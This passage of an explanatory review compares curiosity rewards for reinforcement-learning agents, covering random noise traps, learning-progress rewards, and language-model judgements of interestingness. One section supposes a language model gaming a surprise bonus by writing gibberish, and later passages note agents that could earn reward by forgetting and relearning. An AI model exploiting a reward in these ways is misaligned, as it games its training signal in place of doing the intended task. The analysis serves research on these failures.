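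In a second test, the extra coordinate was an ordinary third dimension in which the agent could move freely, although the goal didn't require it. The Random Network Distillation agent covered 65% of the 1,331 cells, and the goal-seeking agent covered 40%. Nothing in this test was random, so a perfect noise filter would not have helped. A curious agent can also waste time on things that are new and learnable but irrelevant to its task.

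### Disagreement among several models

Another approach trains several models to predict the next state and rewards the agent where they disagree. If μₖ is the prediction of model *k*, μ̄ is the average prediction and there are *M* models, the reward is

*r* = (1/*M*) Σₖ ‖μₖ(*s*, *a*) − μ̄(*s*, *a*)‖².

Suppose five models predict a pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. Because they start from different random weights, they first guess 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward is the variance of these guesses, 0.04. Training moves all five towards 0.5. Once they all guess 0.5, each still makes a squared error of 0.25 at every step, but the reward is zero because they agree. They would also come to agree on a pixel that is always white.

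In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid worlds, agents with this reward kept exploring despite the noise. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison of seven curiosity rewards on twelve tasks, with no task reward and five runs per method on each task. In five of the tasks, the agent could trigger noise. In three grid worlds, dropping an object changed the colours of the floor or of an orb. In a maze that a four-legged robot had to learn to walk through, one motor command changed the wall colours. In a button puzzle, pressing the centre button changed the look of the robot arm.

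Plan2Explore, a 2020 method that rewards disagreement, was one of only two methods that still solved the noisy grid worlds with any regularity. In the robot's maze, however, the noise reduced the area it covered. Mavor-Parker and colleagues likewise conclude that ensembles cannot reliably resist random observations. Joseph and colleagues write that disagreement is immune to such noise by construction, which is hard to reconcile with the maze result.

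A likely reason is that the models have to predict the noise and also receive it as input. When the walls change colour, each model has to predict what happens next from a combination of colours it may never have seen. Their predictions can differ even if they have all learned that the next colours are unpredictable. The opposite failure can also happen, because models trained on the same data may agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent then gets no reward for checking it.

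### Memory of the current episode

Savinov and colleagues, whose curious agents fired at walls, proposed a reward based on how far the agent has come. The agent stores observations from the current episode, and a separate network estimates whether it could get from one observation to another within a few steps. With *C* as the estimated closeness of a new observation to those in memory, the reward is

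*r* = α(β − *C*),

where α sets the scale and β sets how close is too close. An observation that earns enough reward joins the memory.

Switching channels should not earn a reward under this rule, because the next channel is always one button press away, however surprising it is. But the network has to use the pictures to estimate how far the agent has moved, which may be impossible if a burst of static hides the surroundings.

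ETD, a 2025 method, measures the distance in time from the current state to each state in memory and uses the smallest distance as the reward. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how randomness can distort this reward. An agent chooses between two branches of equal length. Every move succeeds on the first branch, but on the second the agent stays where it is 90% of the time. An agent that maximises ETD's reward chooses the second branch, because the delays make neighbouring states seem far apart.

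Joseph and colleagues tested E3B, which rewards observations that differ from those earlier in the episode. With noise, it solved almost none of the grid worlds, and it had the lowest overall score of the seven methods. The comparison put E3B at a disadvantage, because the agents learned from imagined sequences of about 15 steps, while episodic methods were designed for long real episodes with much more to remember. The poor results with noise still make sense, since a floor with new random colours differs from every earlier floor.

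### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, keeps the prediction error but subtracts the part that it attributes to noise. Its network has two outputs, a prediction μ̂ of the next state and a variance σ̂² for each pixel, which estimates how far off the prediction will be. The reward is

*r* = ‖*s*′ − μ̂‖² − η Σ σ̂²,

where the sum runs over the pixels and η sets how much variance to subtract. For each pixel, training minimises

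(*s*′ − μ̂)² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂².

A higher variance reduces the effect of an error on the first term but increases the second term. If the average squared error is *e*, the best variance is *e*/λ. With λ and η both equal to 1, a random pixel has an average squared error of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its average reward is zero.

In a first test, a network had to predict which image would follow a handwritten digit. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor gave much higher rewards for the random digits, while the new network learned to give equal rewards in both cases. In the noisy grid worlds, the agent explored almost as well as it did without noise. When the two video games included the noise action, it did better than Random Network Distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and an agent that predicted pixels.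 Without noise, Random Network Distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did better than the new agent.

The settings make these results harder to interpret. In the grid worlds, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which makes the best variance estimate ten times the actual error. A random pixel would then give an average reward of 0.25 − 2.5, or −2.25. They avoided this by setting negative rewards to zero. In the video games, they used a λ of 1 and an η of 2 without this correction, so a random pixel would give an average reward of −0.25. These settings penalize the agent for encountering noise, so its success may be due partly to that penalty and not only to an accurate estimate of variance.

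A more basic problem is that the variance output learns from the same errors as the prediction. If the network takes a long time to discover a learnable pattern, its errors until then look just like errors from noise. The variance rises to match them, the reward falls to zero, and the agent may leave before it has learned anything. A curious agent most needs accurate judgments in unfamiliar places, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates can be unreliable there. They also acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the right part of the error.

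Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment with Bank Heist also shows why a game's score can be a poor measure of exploration. An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept triggering the game's random events by driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite. Banks sometimes appeared on top of its car, so its score rose while it covered less of the maze. When they subtracted the expected noise, the agent explored more of the maze but scored less.

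### Explaining the noise after the event

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett and colleagues separate noise from novelty after the agent has seen what happened. One network looks at the outcome and produces a summary *z* of whatever nobody could have predicted. Another network then reconstructs the outcome from the old state, the action and *z*. In its simplest form, the reward is the reconstruction error:

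*r* = ‖*g*(*s*, *a*, *z*) − *s*′‖².

Suppose the agent flips a coin. Before the flip, it can't predict the result better than chance, but afterwards *z* can record "heads", and the second network reconstructs the outcome perfectly. The reward falls to zero even though the coin is still unpredictable.

If *z* copied the whole outcome, the agent would never find anything interesting, so Jarrett and colleagues train *z* to be independent of the state and the action. For example, if the red door always leads to the kitchen, *z* must not record "kitchen", because that depends on which door the agent chose. The second network has to learn what is behind the red door instead. But *z* may record the result of a coin flip, which depends on neither the state nor the action.

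In Jarrett and colleagues' tests, sticky actions stopped BYOL-Explore from finding new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With the hindsight reward, the agent explored the game well despite sticky actions, and in the deterministic game it did about as well as it had without the new reward. This is good evidence that the method handles randomness in how the world responds, which adding static to a picture does not test.

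The method still has to check that *z* is independent of the state and action, and in practice another learned network does this. If that network is too weak to find the rule behind the digits of π, *z* can record each digit as noise, and the agent loses interest. The agent might also ignore patterns that a little more training would have revealed.

### Counting the same uncertainty only once

Joseph and colleagues' own method, Conditional Information Gain or CIG, starts from disagreement among models. Like Plan2Explore, it lets the agent practise on short sequences imagined by a learned model of the world. Plan2Explore scores each step separately. An imagined route that returns to the same uncertain corridor junction fifteen times gets the full reward fifteen times, although one real visit might answer the question. CIG subtracts whatever the earlier steps of the route already cover:

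*r*ₜ = log(*K*ₜₜ + σ²*d* − **k**ᵀ*K̃*⁻¹**k**).

*K*ₜₜ is the disagreement at step *t*, and σ²*d* is an estimate of the noise, where *d* is the number of values in a state. The vector **k** contains a measure of how far the models disagree in the same way at step *t* and at each earlier step. The matrix *K̃* contains the same measure for each pair of earlier steps, with the noise estimate added along its diagonal.

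Suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the noise estimate is 1. The first step earns a reward of log 5, or 1.61. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at the second step, it earns log(5 − 4²/5), or 0.59. If their disagreement at the second step is unrelated to the first, it earns the full 1.61. Once all the models agree, whether on a fact or on the average of some noise, any step earns log 1, or zero.

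With five models, the information gain is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, because exploring amounts to finding out which of the five is right. A single observation could settle that, leaving nothing to reward afterwards. Joseph and colleagues' formula avoids this by adding up the disagreement across all the values in a state before comparing steps. Without this change, the robot soon stopped reaching new parts of its maze. But the resulting reward is no longer an upper bound on the information gained, so the method's name is slightly misleading.

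CIG did best in four of the five noisy tasks. In the robot's maze, it covered nearly as much ground as it had without noise. The exception was the noisy button puzzle, where a combination of E3B and Plan2Explore did better than CIG. That combination also did better with noise than without it, which Joseph and colleagues cannot explain. They estimate that, on a task chosen at random from all twelve, CIG has a probability above 0.79 of beating any given rival.

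In one grid world without noise, APT, which rewards observations far from their nearest neighbours, solved the task about twice as often as CIG. When Joseph and colleagues added noise to that world, APT almost never solved it. The noise in all five tasks changed only colours, not the agent's position or the effects of its actions, so the results don't show how CIG would cope with slippery floors or sticky controls.

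The extra calculation takes little compute for imagined sequences of 15 steps, which need a table of only 225 entries. A real episode of 1,000 steps would need a table of a million entries, and the work of processing it grows with the cube of the sequence's length.

### Looking for unpredictable futures

Mohamed and colleagues' method, C-TeC, learns which later states tend to follow from a state and an action. One network encodes the state and action as φ(*s*, *a*), and another encodes a later state as ψ(*s*_f). Training brings the codes together when the later state really came from the same run, and pushes them apart when it came from another. The reward is the distance that remains between the codes of an action and a state that did follow it:

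*r* = ‖φ(*s*, *a*) − ψ(*s*_f)‖.

The agent's reward is therefore highest when its action gives the networks little information about where it will end up. Static shouldn't affect this, because a random pattern on the screen does not help identify which later state belongs to which run. Training does not push the networks to encode the pattern, much as it does not push the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to encode leaves moving in a breeze.

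Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, and the agent covered the whole grid. They report no other method on the same grid, so the result does not show how strong a trap the noise was. The better evidence for the method comes from tasks without added noise. In a maze, a simulated humanoid explored more with this method than with Random Network Distillation or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and it learned to escape by jumping over a wall. The method did worse than ETD at moving a cube with a robot arm.

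Action noise may be a serious problem for C-TeC. If the networks learn perfectly, Mohamed and colleagues show, the average reward becomes

−*D*(*p*(*s*_f | *s*, *a*) ‖ *p*(*s*_f)),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much the state and action reveal about the future, so the reward is highest, at zero, when they reveal nothing. Now suppose the agent carries a television that stays on one of eight equally common channels until the agent presses a button. If it leaves the television alone, the current channel predicts all the later ones, which costs log₂ 8, or three bits, of reward. If it keeps pressing the button, no channel predicts a later one and the cost disappears. The formula therefore gives the agent a reason to keep changing channels, and a noisy region with no button does not test for this.

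Mohamed and colleagues consider it an advantage that C-TeC's reward never fades to zero as the agent learns about its environment. This may help the agent keep exploring in a large world, but it also means that C-TeC has no equivalent of the boredom in Schmidhuber's theory.

### A language model as its own source of noise

A language model in training can generate noise without a TV, because it chooses each fragment of its answer partly at random. Suppose a designer rewards it for correct answers to maths problems and adds a curiosity bonus for surprise, measured as the average −log₂ *p* of the fragments it writes. If the model learned to choose evenly among 100,000 fragments, it would write gibberish and receive an unending bonus of 16.6 bits per fragment. The gibberish would serve as action noise. Giving the bonus only for correct answers would reduce the problem, but the model could still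 write a page of gibberish before the right number.

Other bonuses would carry over with the same strengths and weaknesses. A designer could train several outputs to estimate the chance that an answer is correct and reward the model when they disagree. If a faulty grader marked some answers at random, the outputs would settle on the same probability and the bonus would fade. Random Network Distillation, applied to the text of the answers, would struggle more with noise because almost every long string of random fragments is new.

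### The methods side by side

Where the table says "should", the entry follows from how the method works and not from a test.

| Method | Signal | Under state noise | Under action noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation | Error in predicting a fixed random network | Stayed longer in the noisy room, but usually reached the goal | Trapped in grid worlds and two video games | One predictor and one fixed network |
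| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | Should lose interest once the models agree | Kept exploring grid worlds, but covered less of the robot's maze | Several models, five in Joseph and colleagues' tests |
| Episodic memory | Distance from earlier observations in the episode | Should depend on whether static hides the surroundings | E3B almost stopped solving the grid worlds | A memory to search at every step |
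| Aleatoric Mapping Agents | Squared error minus predicted variance | Learned to ignore random digits | Explored grid worlds and video games well | A second output, and two settings to tune |
| Curiosity in Hindsight | Error that remains after accounting for chance | Explored Montezuma's Revenge well despite sticky actions | Should lose interest once *z* records the random part | Extra networks to produce *z* and check its independence |
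| CIG | Disagreement that earlier steps don't cover | Should lose interest once the models agree | Best in four of five tasks | Several models, and a calculation that grows quickly with the length of the sequence |
| C-TeC | How little an action reveals about later states | Covered the whole grid, with no rival for comparison | Should favour changing channels | Two encoders trained on past runs |

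## Experiments with rewards for learning progress

Random Network Distillation, ensembles and the Aleatoric Mapping Agent all estimate how much an agent could still learn. A reward for learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, depends instead on whether the agent is improving. Computing it requires comparing the agent with an earlier version of itself. Some researchers keep the old model and run it alongside the new one. Some record errors separately for each region of the world or each task, and compare recent averages with older ones. Others avoid storing the old model by training a second network to predict the model's error.

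### How chance can look like progress

In a hypothetical example, an agent looks eight times at a screen of 100 random pixels and eight times at a screen with a new pattern that it can learn. At each look, it guesses every pixel and counts its mistakes. These numbers are made up, but anyone who guesses 100 random pixels will get about 50 wrong, give or take 5.

| Look | Mistakes on static | Improvement | Mistakes on the pattern | Improvement |
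|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | – | 52 | – |
| 2 | 47 | 5 | 46 | 6 |
| 3 | 55 | −8 | 41 | 5 |
| 4 | 49 | 6 | 36 | 5 |
| 5 | 44 | 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 6 | 53 | −9 | 28 | 4 |
| 7 | 50 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 22 | 3 |

The plain improvements add up to 2 on static and 30 on the pattern, as a designer would want. But if the designer sets negative rewards to zero, the total for static is 19. If the reward is the absolute size of the change, the total for static is 36, which is more than for the pattern. The reward from the pattern will also run out, while predictions of static will keep getting better and worse by chance.

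Averaging reduces the problem. Between the first four looks and the last four, the average number of mistakes falls by 1.5 on static and by 17 on the pattern. Averaging over more looks is more reliable but takes longer. Two single looks at static typically differ by about 7 mistakes. Two averages of 25 looks differ by about 1.4, but the agent needs 50 looks before it has its first estimate.

Testing the old and new models on the same observation doesn't fully remove the effect of luck. If the new model has just trained on that observation, it will do better on it even if the observation was pure chance. For example, if a predictor always moves its guess a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen, its error on that observation shrinks by a tenth every time, so a reward for the improvement is a tenth of the prediction error. On static this reward never ends, so the agent has the same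 fault as the 1990 design. Schmidhuber's 2008 formula avoids this because it tests both models on the whole history, where a better fit to the latest frame of static tends to mean a worse fit to earlier ones.

### Robots on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, rewarded robots for progress within each kind of activity. An earlier system by Kaplan and Oudeyer had compared a robot's latest prediction errors with slightly older ones, whatever the robot was doing. That works only if the robot has a single activity. If a robot stopped trying to grip a toy, which it predicts badly, and turned to a blank wall, which it predicts well, its error would fall and it would be rewarded without having learned anything. It would therefore earn the most reward by switching back and forth between the two.

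The new system stores every experience and begins with a single region that contains all of them. When a region becomes too full, the system splits it at some value of one sensor or one motor setting, choosing the split that leaves the results within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. Progress in a region is how far the average of its most recent 25 or so errors has fallen since the same average was taken 15 errors earlier. The robot usually chooses an action from the region with the most progress, but sometimes acts at random.

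In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot was in a room with a toy that reacted to its sounds. Some pitches made the toy jump to the robot, some made it stop, and some made it move at random. The robot tried everything for about 250 actions. It then concentrated on making the toy jump, which always reduced the distance between them to zero. Later it concentrated on making the toy stop, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove. It rarely made the sounds that set off random movement. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the distance to the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The random robot spent a third of its actions on the stationary toy, while the curious one eventually spent 85%, so the extra practice could account for most of the gain.

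The better-known experiment put AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, and it could sense whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. In one run, it began by acting at random, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, and after that it bashed without looking at anything in particular. It then watched a toy go in and out of view, learned to bite the right toy, and finally learned to bash the other one.

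*What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (2015), a later account, reports that the same coarse stages often appear when researchers repeat the experiment. Oudeyer and colleagues had already measured how often in simulation, because a run with the real robot took hours. They fitted a model of the mat to several thousand of the robot's actions and ran 200 simulated experiments. In 34% of them, the robot first spent a while just looking around, bit aimlessly before it concentrated on biting the right toy, and bashed aimlessly before it concentrated on bashing the right one. The biting and bashing phases could come in either order. The robot went through a period of frequent successful bites in every simulated run, and of frequent successful bashes in 78%.

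Nobody programmed this sequence, but the designers influenced it by choosing the movements. Looking around has two settings, biting has three and bashing has four, and the robot tended to take them up in that order. The experiment shows that a reward for progress can produce stages, but other curiosity rewards might produce them too, because the designers didn't try a robot with a different one on the mat.

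### Learning Progress Monitoring

Dividing the world into regions becomes difficult when each observation is an image with thousands of pixels. Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a network instead. One network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation. The other, the error model, looks at the current observation and action and predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. The reward is

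*r* = *g*(*o*, *a*) − log *e*,

where *g*(*o*, *a*) is the error model's prediction of the old log error and *e* is the current dynamics model's mean squared error on the observation that has just arrived.

If the old model's expected error was 0.2 and the new model's error is 0.1, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. On static, the error model learns the average log error, and the actual errors scatter around it, so gains and losses cancel. The agent computes the error before it trains on the new observation, so it isn't rewarded for fitting noise. Because the reward is logarithmic, halving an error of 0.002 earns as much as halving an error of 0.2, so an agent might spend time improving predictions that are already good.

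Hou and colleagues first repeated Mavor-Parker and colleagues' test with handwritten digits. Their reward fell to zero for both the predictable and the random digits after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's reward took about 400 steps to do so, and for part of that time it was higher for the random digits. ETD, the method based on distance in time, continued to give a higher reward for the random digits.

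Agents then explored a 3-D maze of three rooms and 2,176 possible states, with no task reward and ten runs per method. In one version, a wall showed random pixels, and in another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most states in both versions, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs.

Hou and colleagues write that their method also covered the most states in the maze without noise, but according to the caption of their own figure, ETD did, with 1,276. The caption is probably right, because their reported average of 1,347.6 states over the three versions implies about 1,269 for their method without noise. The difference of seven states hardly matters. The method also covered 165 more states with a noisy wall than without one, which is more surprising because noise should not help an agent that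 ignores it. That gap may reflect variation between runs, in which case the method's average lead of 95 states over its nearest rival is also uncertain.

MountainCar is a simple task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and returned random readings. EME, the only new method in this comparison, dates from 2024 and is based on a learned distance between states.

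| Method | Bins visited without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| ETD | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

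Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least when noise was added, but four of its six rivals explored more without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also weak evidence, because each method had only five runs and Learning Progress Monitoring's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, more than twice the lead. Noise clearly ruined exploration by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and EME, which were among the best explorers without it.

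On Atari games, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. The noisy versions of the games added two buttons that had no effect on play but replaced the screen with a random photograph. With this noise, Learning Progress Monitoring's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but scored zero with it. An agent lost nothing by avoiding the extra buttons, so a game in which the useful actions have random results would be a harder test.

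In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, while Random Network Distillation took 40 to 50 million to do so. The intrinsic reward faded as the agent became familiar with the first rooms and rose sharply when it entered a new part of the game, as Schmidhuber's theory of interest predicts. In a small grid world with deadly lava, the method did about as well as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

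### Whether more reward means more information

Hou and colleagues also call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which should mean that an observation with more information gain always brings more reward. Their theorem proves that

*r* ≥ IG / *c*,

where IG is the information gain and *c* is a positive constant, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This is a lower limit on the reward. It allows an observation with little information gain to bring a very large reward.

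A small example shows that this can happen under the theorem's assumptions. An agent has four equally likely models of the world, and *c* is 1. The theorem's reward is then the average number of bits by which the four models fit the data worse than the best one does. If an observation fits two models equally well and the other two a million times worse, the agent has narrowed four models down to two. Its information gain is one bit, and the reward is half of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 10 bits. If the observation instead fits one model 100 times better than each of the other three, the agent becomes 97% sure of that model. Its information gain is about 1.8 bits, but the reward is only three quarters of log₂ 100, or about 5 bits.

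So the theorem supports a weaker claim, that an agent gets no reward if it learns nothing and at least a certain amount if it learns a lot. This still helps against static. But even this claim is about an average over every model the agent considers possible, while the real agent has one dynamics model and averages over its recent errors.

A further theorem is supposed to show that the error model is necessary, because comparing the new model with a single old one could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. This can only happen if the old model fits the data better than the new one. Hou and colleagues say that in practice they use the best-fitting model as the new one, which prevents this. The practical argument for the error model is that averages are less noisy than single comparisons, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

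### Curiosity-Critic

*Curiosity-Critic*, from April 2026, starts from a reward much closer to Schmidhuber's 2008 formula. After each training step, it adds up the improvement on everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this directly would mean running the model on the whole history at every step. But if the agent doesn't discount the future, the sum over a whole training run simplifies in the same way as the sum of Schmidhuber's rewards. For each observation, all the errors in between cancel, leaving the error when the agent saw it minus the error at the end of training. The agent can therefore use this as its reward at each step:

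reward = current error − final error.

The final error isn't known yet, so a second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to predict the error that remains just after each update. Its task is easier than the main model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict.

The test world was the grid of 900 cells, half of them learnable and half noisy. Each learnable cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each noisy cell showed new random pixels at every visit. With the best possible guesses, the error on a noisy cell is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The critic came within 5% of this value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there.

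| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Random Network Distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None, with random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random Network Distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
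| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent rewarded for one-step improvement learned less than the agent that moved at random. *Curiosity-Critic* presents this reward as Schmidhuber's 1991 method, but the reward is a simplified version of it. It compares the model's error on an observation just before and just after training on it, so the agent can earn reward by fitting random static. Schmidhuber's agent had an extra network to average out such changes in error. The result is therefore good evidence against the raw comparison but little evidence about his full design.

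Random movement was also unusually effective here. The grid had no walls and the agent started on the border between the halves, so it could easily wander into the learnable half. In a maze, a random agent might never get there. The experiment still shows that a poor estimate of progress can be worse than no curiosity at all. The critic has been tested only on this grid, so we don't know how well it works with images or in larger worlds.

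### Choosing goals for a language model

A language-model agent can also use learning progress to decide what to practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MAGELLAN*, using Little-Zoo, a text world in which an agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Plants need water, herbivores need plants, and carnivores need herbivores. The agent had 25,000 goals, each an instruction combined with a set of available objects. Of these, 80% were impossible because the necessary objects were missing, 16% only required picking something up, 3.2% involved plants, 0.7% involved herbivores, and 0.1% (25 goals) involved carnivores.

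The obvious way to measure progress is to test the agent on every goal at regular intervals. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once after every 1,000 training episodes would add 1.25 million test episodes to a run of 50,000. Recording only the results of practice requires no extra episodes, but even in a run of 500,000, an agent that divided its practice equally among the goals would try each one only 20 times.

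MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to read a goal and predict the agent's chance of success. It also keeps older versions of this predictor. The learning progress on a goal is

|predicted success now − predicted success earlier|,

and the agent picks goals in proportion to it, apart from a share of random choices that shrinks from 100% to 20%. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, one success at growing a lion can raise the predicted success for other carnivores, including some the agent has never tried.

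Over 500,000 episodes and eight runs, this was the only method to reach 90% success in all four kinds of possible goal without expert help. When Gaven and colleagues tested it on new goals of the same kinds, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53 because it predicted zero success on any goal it hadn't been trained on.

A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had sorted the possible goals by kind and put all the impossible ones into a single group, which the method could soon ignore. MAGELLAN had to learn which goals were impossible, but it doesn't need experts to sort them, which is an advantage in worlds where sorting would be impractical.

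Little-Zoo has no randomness, so an impossible goal fails every time and its predicted success settles near zero. A goal that succeeded or failed at random would be a harder test, because its predicted success might keep rising and falling, and the method uses the absolute value of the change, so it would count every rise or fall as progress. Gaven and colleagues used a small language model with 248 million parameters, and they advise against assuming the results hold for open-ended learning in the real world.

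### Delay, forgetting and slow learning

All of these estimates are based on past results. When Oudeyer and colleagues' robot has nothing more to learn in a region, its averages still include old errors for about 40 more visits, so the region keeps looking interesting. Pooling similar situations, as MAGELLAN's predictor does, gives faster estimates but can hide progress. If an agent is improving at one goal and the estimate averages it with nine impossible ones, the progress looks a tenth as large.

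Forgetting is a harder problem, because neural networks often lose old skills while they learn new ones. If lost skill counts as zero, an agent can earn the same reward again by relearning, as with the alternating string. MAGELLAN uses the absolute value of the change in success, so its agent is also rewarded for forgetting. If its success at a task falls from 90% to 60% while it practises something else, and then recovers, it earns 30 points for the decline and 30 for the recovery. Gaven and colleagues use the absolute value so that the agent notices declining skills and practises them. This is sensible for a limited agent, but it could switch indefinitely between two tasks that interfere with each other.

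Curiosity-Critic has a similar weakness. If the model forgets a pattern for which the critic still estimates a low error, the agent gets a large reward the next time it encounters that pattern. Oudeyer and colleagues avoided most forgetting by giving each region its own predictor, so that training in one region could not overwrite what was learned in another.

No agent in these experiments was reported to have learned to forget in order to earn reward. The grid experiment may show ordinary forgetting, however. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did, but its final error there was more than twice as large. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the larger error to the time the agent spent on noisy cells, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the random agent spent even more time on them. The model trained only on the latest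 observation at each step, so the order of the visits may have caused it to lose patterns it had already learned.

Finally, an agent can mistake slow learning for noise, as the Aleatoric Mapping Agent can. If its mistakes on a 100-pixel screen fall by one every 50 looks, the improvement is too small to detect among chance differences of 7. *Curiosity-Critic* acknowledges that its estimate of the noise also includes errors the current model can't remove. It presents this as an efficient use of a limited model, which is reasonable as long as the model's abilities stay the same. But an agent that can't yet grow herbivores makes no progress on carnivores, even if they are learnable, and by the end of training MAGELLAN still classed a few carnivore goals as impossible.

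An agent can discover that such a goal has become learnable only by trying it when its record gives it no reason to. MAGELLAN relies on random choices for this. Once these make up 20% of all its choices, they lead to a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 episodes. The method with expert groups chooses at random among five groups, so it tries a carnivore goal by chance about once in 25 episodes.

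## Experiments that let language models judge what is interesting

An agent rewarded for learning progress should ignore static, but it can still spend its whole training on tasks that are learnable and pointless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Ten different pieces can be arranged in ten places in 3.6 million ways. If the agent's success at each arrangement starts low and rises with practice, each counts as progress, and the agent may never move on to cooking.

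Part of the problem comes from measuring progress separately for each task. An agent that can already put cutlery where it is told to learns almost nothing from a new instruction, so a measure of compression progress over its whole history should give it little reward. But endless variants can also earn compression progress, because an agent can make the same discovery again with every new key to the encryption device. Looks wanted to weight progress by what people care about. Zhang and colleagues get such weights from a language model, reasoning that it has trained on vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

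### Choosing among learnable tasks

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) first measures learning progress on each task by comparing a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate, counting changes at low success rates more heavily. A language model then receives a description of the world, the tasks the agent already does well and a list of candidate tasks, and labels each candidate as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001, then picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

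If five interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same progress, using the language model cuts the boring tasks' share of the agent's practice from about 95% to less than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang's team chose 15 Crafter tasks as interesting, then added 90 that repeated these in larger numbers, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 kinds of instruction, such as going to one object and then picking up another. AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 suggested new ones, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded.

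| Tasks learned (median of ten runs) | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (no limit) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and above 60% in the kitchen.

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks than the agent guided by progress alone, roughly 68 against 46, although it rarely practised them. Collecting seven pieces of wood is probably easy for an agent that reliably collects one. The progress-only agent therefore spent much of its time on skills it would have picked up anyway.

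The language model's part was fairly easy, because Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and numerical repeats are easy to recognise. When they replaced the model with their own labels, the results were almost the same. The model also handled synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and combinations of two known tasks. Nearly everyone would agree on these cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model judges tasks whose value is in doubt.

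In the kitchen experiment, a task's interest is hard to separate from its difficulty. The two rival methods drew random tasks with up to ten conditions, such as picking up and breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. OMNI used GPT-4, with instructions to suggest tasks the agent could learn. OMNI's agent may have learned more tasks because its tasks were easier.

### Writing new worlds in code

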